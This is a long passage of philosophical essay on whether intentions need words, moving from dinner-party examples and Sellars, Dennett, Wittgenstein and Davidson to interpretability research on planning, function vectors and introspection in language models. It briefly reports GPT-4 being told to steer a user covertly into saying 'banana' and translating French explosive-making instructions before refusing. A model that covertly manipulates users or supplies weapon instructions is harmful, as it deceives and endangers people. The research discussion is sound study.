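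Both suggestions assume that behaviour fits a system either by accident or because the agent has the system in mind. Sellars argued for a third possibility. A bee back from a clover field turns and wiggles in a dance. No bee has the dance in mind, but each wiggle occurs because of its place in the dance, since groups of bees whose wiring produced the dance survived better than others. Training can do something similar within one lifetime. A child rewarded for completing patterns of words properly eventually says things because of their place in the language, though she still can't state a single rule.

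This is what Sellars called pattern-governed behaviour. In his later definition, quoted in Akagi's *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (2009), such behaviour shows a pattern because training strengthened the tendency to behave this way and weakened the alternatives, not because it was "brought about by the intention that it exhibit this pattern". Akagi points out that it can still be correct or incorrect. Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, and people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved, although neither is an action performed by following a rule.

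Pattern-governed behaviour is therefore not intentional by itself. An English speaker who says "red car" and not "car red" is following a pattern, but she seldom means to. Sellars thought that intentional behaviour also required obedience to a rule. A chess player sees that a bishop is checking his king, thinks that he ought to block it with a pawn, and does so. The rule helps to cause the move. If only obedience to a rule could turn a trained pattern into a purpose, something like the language requirement would still hold.

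But the host doesn't intend her remarks to form a pattern, and she would rather nobody noticed one. She intends a result, which is to spare her friend a conversation about lawyers. The pattern appears because she chooses each remark for that result. Sellars's definition excludes an intention to produce the pattern but allows an intention like hers. Control by a result may then be what must be added to training, and the rats that stopped pressing for pellets they no longer wanted seemed to have that control without any sentences.

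### Three things a pattern could be

The claim that an intention is a pattern could mean at least three things. The pattern could be a regularity produced by training, one that lets other people predict the agent, or an inner state that controls a whole stretch of talk.

A different host might have had a father who glared at anyone who mentioned a quarrel at the table. As a child she learned to talk about food and holidays at these moments, and she still does. She might make the same six remarks in an evening, and her training would explain when she made each one. But she would make them even if none of her guests had ever been married. Her remarks are a trained regularity, and she isn't making them to spare anyone.

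Suppose an observant guest is sitting across the table from the original host. After her third interruption, he realises that she is protecting her friend. When someone begins a story about a removal van, he expects her to interrupt again. He can't tell whether she will mention potatoes or Portugal, but he knows roughly when she will speak and what it will achieve.

The guest is using what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means working out what an agent in the host's position ought to believe and want, then predicting that she will do what makes sense given those beliefs and wants. We could in principle predict her from the physics of her body instead, which Dennett called the physical stance. With an alarm clock, we usually take the design stance and assume that it will do what its makers built it to do. Dennett held that anything we can reliably predict from the intentional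 stance really has beliefs and intentions, a view called interpretationism.

Dennett thought only some such descriptions are worth giving. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we learn nothing new about the lectern from this. The guest does learn something from the description of the host. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and he thought they would still miss a real pattern. At this table, they would miss that offering potatoes and asking about Portugal are two ways of doing the same thing.

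Interpretationism easily explains how someone could have a purpose without a sentence for it. Dennett recalled a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know when playing against the program, but nothing in it stated this rule. The tendency came from many instructions working together. Dennett denied that every belief or intention we attribute to a system must have its own separate item inside it, though he didn't dispute that something inside the system must produce its behaviour.

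The drawback is that purposes become very common. We can predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, and Dennett accepted that it has beliefs and desires of a minimal kind. Davidson's heat-seeking missile would presumably have them too, though Davidson thought that only its builders wanted anything. The guest could also make the same successful predictions about the host with the glaring father, at least while the divorced friend stayed at the table. An interpretationist can answer that the guest hasn't seen enough, and that he would attribute different purposes to the two hosts if he knew how each would behave after the friend left.

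The remaining possibility is that a state in the host controls the conversation and lasts while topics come and go. When the talk drifts towards the divorce, this state makes some remarks more likely and others less, and it stops doing so when there is nothing to prevent. The mind-set in Dennett's account of speech production works in roughly this way. Such a state need not be a sentence, but it probably requires concepts. Lawyers, removal vans and school holidays don't look or sound alike, but they are all connected to divorce. A state that responds to all of them must somehow register that connection, so it fits the concept requirement better than the language requirement.

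A single host could show all three patterns. She might have learned how to change a subject while growing up, a state formed that evening might be guiding her speech through that skill, and the result might be obvious to the guest. But only the controlling state is active in her as she speaks.

### A minute cut out of the evening

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein would have been suspicious of the search for an inner state. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he considers someone who is interrupted but still knows what he was going to say. The speaker may remember a few details, such as having opened his mouth. Wittgenstein compares these to a snapshot in which only a hand, part of a face and a hat are visible. The details don't show how the sentence would have ended, but the speaker can still say what he intended to say. Wittgenstein concluded that the speaker doesn't read his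 intention off a process he remembers.

McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, connects this with Wittgenstein's discussion of a pupil who sees the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, or noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or had nothing particular in mind. Even thinking of the formula wouldn't be enough to entitle him to say that he can go on, since it could occur to someone who didn't know how to use it. He is entitled to say so partly because he has learned algebra and used such formulas before.

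The same is true of silent sentences. Suppose the words "keep them off the divorce" did run through the host's head. She might have been remembering her sister's advice, or making fun of it. Wittgenstein observes that a person can say "Now I'll deceive him" without being quite serious. So having a sentence in your head isn't enough to give you a purpose, even if it turned out to be necessary.

Wittgenstein also held that intentions depend on customs. Nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist. The host's purpose similarly depends on marriage, divorce and ideas about what to avoid saying at dinner, which people could hardly have without language. This is a reason to think that only members of a community with a language could have a purpose like hers, but not that she put it into words. It also doesn't apply to every purpose, since Wittgenstein's own example of the natural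 expression of an intention was a cat stalking a bird.

These arguments are stronger against some inner states than others. Wittgenstein imagined that a particular tickle accompanied each of his intentions, and asked what would justify calling the tickle the intention. Nothing would, because the tickle does nothing. A controlling state is a better candidate for an intention because it affects behavior.

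The host's inner state might not have been the same intention in other surroundings. Wittgenstein imagined one minute of a coronation in a place where gold is the cheapest metal and a crown is seen as a parody of a respectable hat. There, the same movements would not crown anybody. Likewise, if a woman in a society without marriage were in exactly the host's brain state for a minute, she would not be trying to keep her guests from talking about a divorce. The host's surroundings help determine what she intends, but an inner state can still be what causes her to act. In the same way, a piece of paper is a cheque only because there are banks, but the paper is still what gets the clerk to pay.

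### If the result were certain anyway

Computer scientists would like a definition of intention that they can apply to a machine without settling these questions, but they have not agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in a well-known textbook, called trying to define intention formally "the road to hell".

According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome of her choice if some alternative would have been at least as good for her, had it also guaranteed that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she must water them to make them grow.

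Suppose someone at dinner mentions lawyers, and the host can ask either about Portugal or about who the lawyer is. Changing the subject is worth 10 to her, and satisfying her slight curiosity about the lawyer is worth 3. If she asks about Portugal, Sam will get out his photos, but she doesn't care whether he does. The table gives the value of each question to her.

| Situation | Ask about Portugal | Ask about the lawyer |
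|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 | 3 |
| The lawyer question would also change the subject | 10 | 13 |
| The lawyer question would also bring out the photos | 10 | 3 |

As things are, she asks about Portugal. Suppose, though, that someone is about to carry in a birthday cake, which will change the subject whatever she asks. The lawyer question would then be the better choice, because it would satisfy her curiosity without keeping the subject going. By this definition, she therefore asked about Portugal intending to change the subject. The photos are a side effect, because she would still ask about Portugal if they were certain anyway. In a similar example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed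 anyway.

The full definition compares expected values, which are averages weighted by probability:

value of the actual choice ≤ value of the alternative, with the intended outcomes made certain

People often act for several reasons at once. Suppose changing the subject is worth only 4 to the host, seeing the photos is also worth 4, and her curiosity is still worth 3. Asking about Portugal is then worth 8. If just one of the two results were certain whichever question she asked, asking about the lawyer would be worth 7, which isn't enough to change her mind. If both were certain, it would be worth 11, so she would ask about the lawyer instead. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an agent to intend several outcomes together, provided no smaller set of them would satisfy the condition. Without this requirement, we could add the photos to the first example and wrongly count them as intended.

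They restrict the circumstances in the same way. If the lights happen to fail just as the host speaks, and everyone starts talking about fuses, she did not intentionally change the subject, because it would have changed no matter what she said.

This version of the definition relies on the agent's beliefs about what would cause what. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

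Researchers can't easily inspect a machine's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of behaviour. To test whether an agent intends an outcome, they guarantee that outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always makes the best available choice, however its situation changes, and changes its action only when it gains by doing so. No person meets these conditions, and Ward and colleagues admit it is unclear how closely language models do.

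The behavioural version does distinguish the two hosts. When the friend goes out to take a phone call, she can't hear any talk of lawyers, so the original host stops steering the conversation, while the one with the glaring father keeps offering potatoes.

Ward and colleagues find the same difference between two programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One had trained on levels with the coin always at the far right, the other on levels where its position varied. On ordinary levels, whether they reached the coin did not distinguish them. But when researchers put the coin right in front of them, the first program ran on to the end of the level and the second did not. By this definition, only the second intended to get the coin.

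They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by telling it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user suggested an apple. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana".

Another test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Because the model changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was certain, the definition seems to imply that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding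 harm. Either way, they had to add words to the conversation to make the outcome certain, and those words had other effects.

The behavioural version also applies to many things. A thermostat turns the heating off if the room is certain to be warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth and say that attributing intentions is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent, which brings them close to Dennett. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes their definition as "behavioral rather than mentalistic" and applies it to an algorithm's design. On that approach, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure, though this reason seems to belong to the designers.

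### Having a reason and acting on it

Even a perfect match between behaviour and purpose may not be enough. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Davidson changed most of their minds with a 1963 essay. In a passage that *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* quotes, he points out that someone may have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it".

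Suppose that at nine o'clock the host offers potatoes only because they are getting cold. She still wants to spare her friend, and because someone has just mentioned lawyers, the observant guest takes the offer as confirmation of his theory. But this time she didn't speak for her friend's sake. Davidson argued that a reason must cause an action to be the reason for it, mainly because he saw no other way to explain the difference between having a reason and acting for that reason.

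An interpretationist can handle this case by asking what else the host would have done. She would have offered the potatoes even if her friend had been out of the room, but she would have said nothing if someone else had already been passing them round. This suggests that she was thinking about the food, and Ward and colleagues' definition yields the same result.

A reason that someone would act on only if another reason were absent is harder to deal with. Suppose, as in the second set of numbers, that changing the subject and seeing the photos are worth 4 each. One host asks about Portugal for both reasons. Another has momentarily forgotten about her friend and asks only to see the photos. If the photos had already been on the table, though, she would have remembered her friend and asked about Portugal to change the subject. Both hosts would still ask if either result were certain, but neither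 would if both were. Their choices match in every case the definition considers, so it wrongly implies that the forgetful host also intended to change the subject.

It seems to make perfect sense to say that one host was moved by concern for her friend and the other wasn't. This makes it hard to deny, as a determined interpretationist could, that there is any further fact about why each of them spoke. If the difference between them is real, it must lie in what was going on in them as they spoke, and of the three patterns, only the controlling state could capture it.

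Some philosophers reject Davidson's conclusion on other grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to her. Others think that acting with an intention involves being directed at a goal in a way that causes can't fully explain. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer makes it hard to see how the agent's own reasons help explain what she does. Any account should address these concerns. But the aim of changing the subject would have made asking about Portugal intelligible to both hosts, so we can't tell from intelligibility which of them acted for that reason. The causal view remains dominant.

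Being caused by a purpose isn't enough either. Louis's plan to kill his uncle made him so nervous that he lost control of his car. The plan caused his uncle's death, but Louis didn't kill him intentionally. The host might be so anxious about the divorce that her hand shakes and she knocks over the wine, and everyone starts talking about how to get stains out of a tablecloth. Her purpose has caused the change of subject she wanted, but she didn't change the subject on purpose. Her purpose caused the accident but didn't guide it, because her hand would have shaken just as much if spilling the wine hadn't helped.

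The same difficulty arises for machines that learn by reward. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing something about if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't require her to plan.

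The paper considers whether a program with no model of its surroundings could satisfy the definition. When training rewards such a program for some result, the program becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it. One might say that the program wants the result, but the paper concedes that it may be a stretch to call anything in it a belief. The host with the glaring father is much like this program, because she offers potatoes now only because offering food used to work, whereas the original host offers them because of the effect they are likely to have this evening.

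To test directly for a controlling state, someone would have to switch off the host's concern for her friend at nine o'clock, change nothing else, and see whether she still asked about Portugal. Nobody can do that to a person, but researchers can attempt something like it with a language model by altering its activations while leaving the text it has read unchanged.

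## Does a language model settle what it will say before it says it?

A language model can produce one token at a time and still have settled something beyond the next word, though people sometimes infer otherwise. The host also says one word at a time, and we can't tell from this how much of her question she has worked out when she starts speaking. Likewise, "it predicts one word at a time" describes how a model's text comes out, not what the model computes on the way to each word. Later rounds can draw on earlier activations, so these activations can hold something that the text won't need for another ten words.

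Training can reward a model for looking ahead. Suppose the model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if "accountant" follows and "a" if "bookkeeper" follows. Even though the model only has to predict the article at this point, it will do better if it has already worked out the noun.

The accountant example comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, in which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model must contain a representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one, which they call backward planning. Being able to read a later word from the model's activations is not enough. Anyone can predict what a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 will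 print next, but the program isn't planning. Similarly, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but it would write "is" next even if it didn't.

To test for planning, then, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the text.

### The carrot and the rabbit

A model could write rhyming verse by improvising, producing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, guessed that Claude worked roughly this way.

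Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the guess on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it produced this line, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the model in a form that is easier to interpret. Its units, called features, often each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular sound or the word "rabbit".

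The researchers traced which features contributed to the final word. Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words in the middle changed too, since "like a starving habit" would not make sense. In another test, they suppressed both words and inserted a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They tried this at several positions, and it changed the final word only at the line break.

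They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it would normally have written about "the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but makes sense throughout. One line written with "rabbit" inserted ended with "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

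This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, about six words ahead. It doesn't quite fit Levelt's model of human speech, in which content comes before words, because Claude had candidates for the last word before it had written anything about them. The two candidates were active at once, which is more like Dennett's account of half-ready remarks competing to be spoken. But Dennett's speakers often find out what they are saying as they say it, whereas Claude was writing toward the line's ending from the first word.

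The 70% figure measures how often Claude followed a plan that someone else had inserted, not how often it forms one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the others or because Claude doesn't always plan. They also say their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successes. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can settle on a word well before producing it, but not that models usually do.

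### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have looked for the same thing in models whose weights are public. The results are mixed.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. It replied with a line that rhymed, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". But they found no feature that both pointed towards "habit" early and influenced the words before it. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

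The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Of 60 programming tasks that it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached no verdict on the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Partway through the sorting command, it wrote a comma because it was going to specify the second item a few tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for that later token, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed.

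In *What's the plan*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report the most positive result. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that planning of this kind is universal. To change a model's rhyme from "brick" to "rain", for example, they averaged its activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme, subtracted the "brick" average from the "rain" average, and added the difference to the model's activations as it finished reading the first line. After a line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", the nine-billion-weight Gemma2 normally wrote that the house stood for years "enduring every trick". With the difference added, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

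The researchers then tested whether the words in the middle of a line make its rhyme more likely. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the last word, and had the model complete them without seeing the first line, so nothing indicated that the line came from a poem. All the models still produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

However, most of the models responded to the change mainly at the last word of the first line. Only two sizes of Gemma showed a pronounced effect at the line break, where Claude's candidate words appeared. The location matters because making the activations at "brick" resemble those for "rain" may do little more than change the word the model has to rhyme with. A model must use the end of the first line to produce a rhyme, but it can do so without having already chosen how the second line will end.

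Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan*, compared the two positions. They had a model read two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They copied its activations at one position from the second reading into the first, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the averages over five such pairs of lines for four of the 14 models they tested.

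| Model | New rhyme after copying at the last word | New rhyme after copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models that relied on the line break. The test used only five pairs of lines, but such a small sample can't explain so large a gap. Ma and Rui could also read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but these models made almost no use of it there and relied instead on the last word of the first line. Someone who had only read the activations would have wrongly concluded that these models plan at the line break.

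Hanna and Ameisen describe how Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights rhyme. Features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse make the model attend to the end of the previous line and retrieve the sound it needs. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for that sound, the larger models adopted a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words leading up to the new rhyme were no better suited to it than the original words were.

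This seems to conflict with what Maar and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the first line was still in the Qwen models' context when they generated the last word, so they could produce the rhyme even if the words in between had set it up poorly.

Over shorter distances, Hanna and Ameisen did find planning in both senses, and it increased with model size. When the right article was "an", the smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing that model's features for words like "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an".

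Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, tested four models with at most 2.6 billion weights and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break. In the clearest case, a word inserted there became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was inserted and the poem already called for the rhyme "out". Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. He treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation of it.

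Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use the line break. Training models to follow instructions seems to help. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models after this training than before it. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B planned before this training too, but sometimes towards the wrong token. All these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so we can't infer much about the leading models from the negative results.

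A model that picks its rhyming word at the last moment may still have settled in advance that it will rhyme. Similarly, when someone mentions lawyers, the host is going to change the subject but may not yet know what she will bring up instead.

### One vector for a task

In 2023, researchers found a part of a model's internal state that specifies the task but not the answer. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "hot: cold", "big: small" and "early: late", and ends with "tall:". A capable model will answer "short". The prompt never says that the task is to give opposites, so something in the model must represent that task.

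Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located it in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Their method had four steps:

1. They had the model read many lists of opposites and averaged the output of each head.
2. They shuffled the answers, so that the lists no longer showed any consistent relation and the model did worse.
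3. As the model read a shuffled list, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the good lists and measured how far this raised the probability of the right answer.
4. They picked the heads that helped most across many tasks and added together their average outputs for opposites.

The sum is a single list of numbers, which they call the function vector for opposites. In GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights, it came from just ten heads:

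effect of a head = probability of the right answer with its output replaced − probability without the replacement

function vector for a task = sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on that task

They then added the vector to the model's activations at the end of a new prompt with no examples. GPT-J's average accuracy across six tasks, including naming capital cities and translating into French, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

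The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a given word "usually means", it gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

The vector seems to be more than a bundle of likely answers. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often indicate what kind of word the answer will be, but that this information alone was not enough to reproduce the vectors' effect. Adding a vector in the later layers also did little, which suggests that it sets off further computation rather than producing the answer directly. The same vector yields "cold" after "hot" and "short" after "tall". This makes it more like the host's purpose than a planned rhyme is, because her purpose also led to a different remark each time.

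According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), a second group, Hendel and colleagues, discovered function vectors at about the same time. Researchers have since studied how general these vectors are. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for opposites that they describe as function vectors. When they replaced these with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave synonyms in French and Chinese as well. The intervention had to be unnaturally strong, at six times the features' usual level.

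*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that in one Llama model, the vector for opposites gave about 74% accuracy whether or not the prompts were laid out like the ones it came from. The vector for translating English into Spanish lost about 18 percentage points when the layout changed. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors also encode the form of the examples. A vector from French examples pushed the model towards French answers, and one from multiple-choice questions made it more likely to write an opening bracket. The study also identified what it calls concept vectors, which depend less on the form of the prompt.

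Function vectors also last only a limited time. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested vectors from different positions in the prompt and found that they usually worked only if they came from the colon just before an answer. The host's purpose, however, lasts through long stretches when nobody mentions anything dangerous. A state that appears only when an answer is due is more like her skill at changing the subject than her reason for changing it.

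### A word in the model's mouth

In these experiments, researchers worked out from the outside what a model was about to say. Jack Lindsey, who led the rhyme study, tested whether a model can use that information itself. He did this with prefills, which are words an experimenter places in a model's reply.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word came to mind. He filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

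He then tried to make the word look intended. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about bread, subtracted its average activations for 100 other words, and added the result to its activations on the sentence that came before "bread". The visible text was unchanged, but the models disowned the word less often. In the bread example, Claude Opus 4.1 said it had meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The reason was so strange that the model then backed away from it.

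Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. For comparison, he ran trials with no insertion and trials with an unrelated concept inserted. Inserting the right concept later, on the question about whether the model had meant the word, didn't have a similar effect. So the concept had to be present before the word, and the model wasn't accepting "bread" just because something had made bread prominent by the time it answered. Lindsey also checked that the models could still copy out the sentence during an insertion, in case he had garbled what they were reading.

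Lindsey compared nine commercial Claude models. The effect was strongest in the two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the others showed it more weakly. The models differ in many ways besides capability, so he doesn't claim to know what explains the gap. He used only one wording of the prompt, and he points out that models never encounter insertions like these in training. The numbers he took to represent bread may also represent other things.

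Lindsey suspects that the mechanism is narrow, perhaps a check on whether a word in the reply fits what the earlier activations had predicted. The insertion worked best at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1. In a different test, the model had to notice that someone had inserted a "thought". It succeeded only about 20% of the time, and the best layer was about two thirds of the way through. If the model used a single general ability to inspect its own states in both tests, the best layer would probably be the same.

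It is also unclear what kind of state the model used. It could have stored a prediction of its answer and compared the prefilled word with that. Or the insertion could have changed how it interpreted the sentence, linking the ticking clock with bread so that "bread" seemed a reasonable reply. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between working out the answer again from the text and looking up an earlier "intention". His result rules out reliance on the text alone, because the text never changed, but it doesn't show that the model had an answer ready. The model may also have been right that it had meant "bread", since with the insertion in place it might have said "bread" without the prefill.

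In the Lund experiment, people who said "grey" but heard "green" often accepted the word they hadn't prepared. The Claude models usually rejected such a word, unless Lindsey had also tampered with what came before it. But the models had an easier task, because "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence, whereas "green" was a likely slip. The models also had to report whether they had meant the word, while the Swedish speakers had to report which word they had said. A closer comparison would use a prefilled word that the model had nearly chosen.

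## Must a model's purpose be in words to steer its text?

When Claude had "rabbit" ready at a line break, that word shaped the whole next line. But the rhyme was itself a word, unlike the host's purpose, so the experiment can't show whether a state must be tied to words to steer text.

A July 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic bears on this more directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified the parts of Claude's activations that were poised to make it say a particular word, either at once or later. They then tested what else these verbalisable representations did, and found that much of the model's silent reasoning depended on them but some of its fluent writing did not.

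### Finding what a model is poised to say

Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number coming out of a calculation changes when someone slightly alters each number going in. Here the numbers going in are an activation at one of the model's earlier layers, and the numbers coming out are activations at the last layer, which the model uses to choose tokens. The researchers computed such tables for a thousand texts and averaged them:

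J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

In this formula, h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in all the texts. With J_ℓ, the researchers could translate any activation from layer ℓ into a ranked list of tokens:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

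Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the last layer. "Norm" puts the result on a standard scale, and the model's own table, W_U, turns it into a score for every token. "Softmax" converts the scores into probabilities.

Averaging across many texts separates what a state represents from how the model uses it in a particular text. Suppose a model is completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Strengthening its representation of a spider should make it more likely to output "8" here. Across a thousand unrelated texts, the same change should mostly make "spider" more likely.

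This is close to silent thinking in Sellars's simple theory, which treats it as being on the verge of saying something. However, the lens detects readiness to say a word rather than a sentence.

A model can be ready to say a word that it never says. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers, and its lists at other layers included "fruit" and "thinking". The lists switched to the rest of "crookedly" only in the last few layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists make no sense, either because nothing there is ready to be said or because the lens can't read what is there.

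About 25 verbalisable representations are typically active at once in a middle layer. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, or how much the model's internal numbers differ from one moment to the next. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping, such as tracking the first digit of a page range in a citation. So most of the model's internal activity is not in a form that it is ready to put into words. But variance doesn't measure how much a representation affects the text, so the verbalisable ones could still have a large effect despite their small share of the activity.

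### What changing one word can do

The researchers tested these effects by swapping one verbalisable representation for another without changing the rest of the activation. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude represented "fight" in advance and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed because "morning" suits "light" better than "coming" does.

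In the sentence about the animal that spins webs, replacing Claude's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Claude had used the idea of a spider to reach its answer without reading or writing the word.

The researchers tested whether any representation of a spider would have worked as well. Without using the lens, they estimated how Claude represented various unspoken intermediate ideas by averaging its activations over prompts that implied the same idea in different ways. They then split each average into a verbalisable part and a remainder. The verbalisable part made up only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but over 90 two-step questions, swapping it alone produced the answer that fitted the new idea 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant verbalisable representations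 fixed, the figure fell to 6%. The remainder had therefore worked mostly by producing verbalisable representations of the new idea at later layers.

The researchers ran a similar comparison on explicit reports, in which Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the verbalisable part of the concept for that of a new item put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. This is less surprising, since they had built the lens to find whatever makes a model say things.

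In another example, Claude read a record of past choices between A and B that ended in A, along with a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" if the outcome was happy and "switch" if it was sad. Swapping these reversed the choice in both cases. "Switch" is closer to a purpose than "spider" is, because it describes what Claude is about to do. But this was only one pair of prompts, and they mentioned both strategies.

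The experiment most like the host's evening tested how Claude avoids a subject. Claude read sentences that hinted at a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the representation of "France" from the earlier middle layers, Claude could still name France when asked to. But when it was supposed to name another country, it became about five times as likely to name France by mistake. Removing the representation of a different country had a much smaller effect.

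Claude seems to have needed the subject in mind, in a form it could have spoken, in order to avoid it. The same may be true of the host, who has to notice that talk of removal vans leads to the subject of divorce before reaching for the potatoes. Unlike the host, though, Claude had explicit instructions to avoid something.

### What carries on without the words

The researchers also gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it was reading a question about each passage. The table shows the results.

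| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
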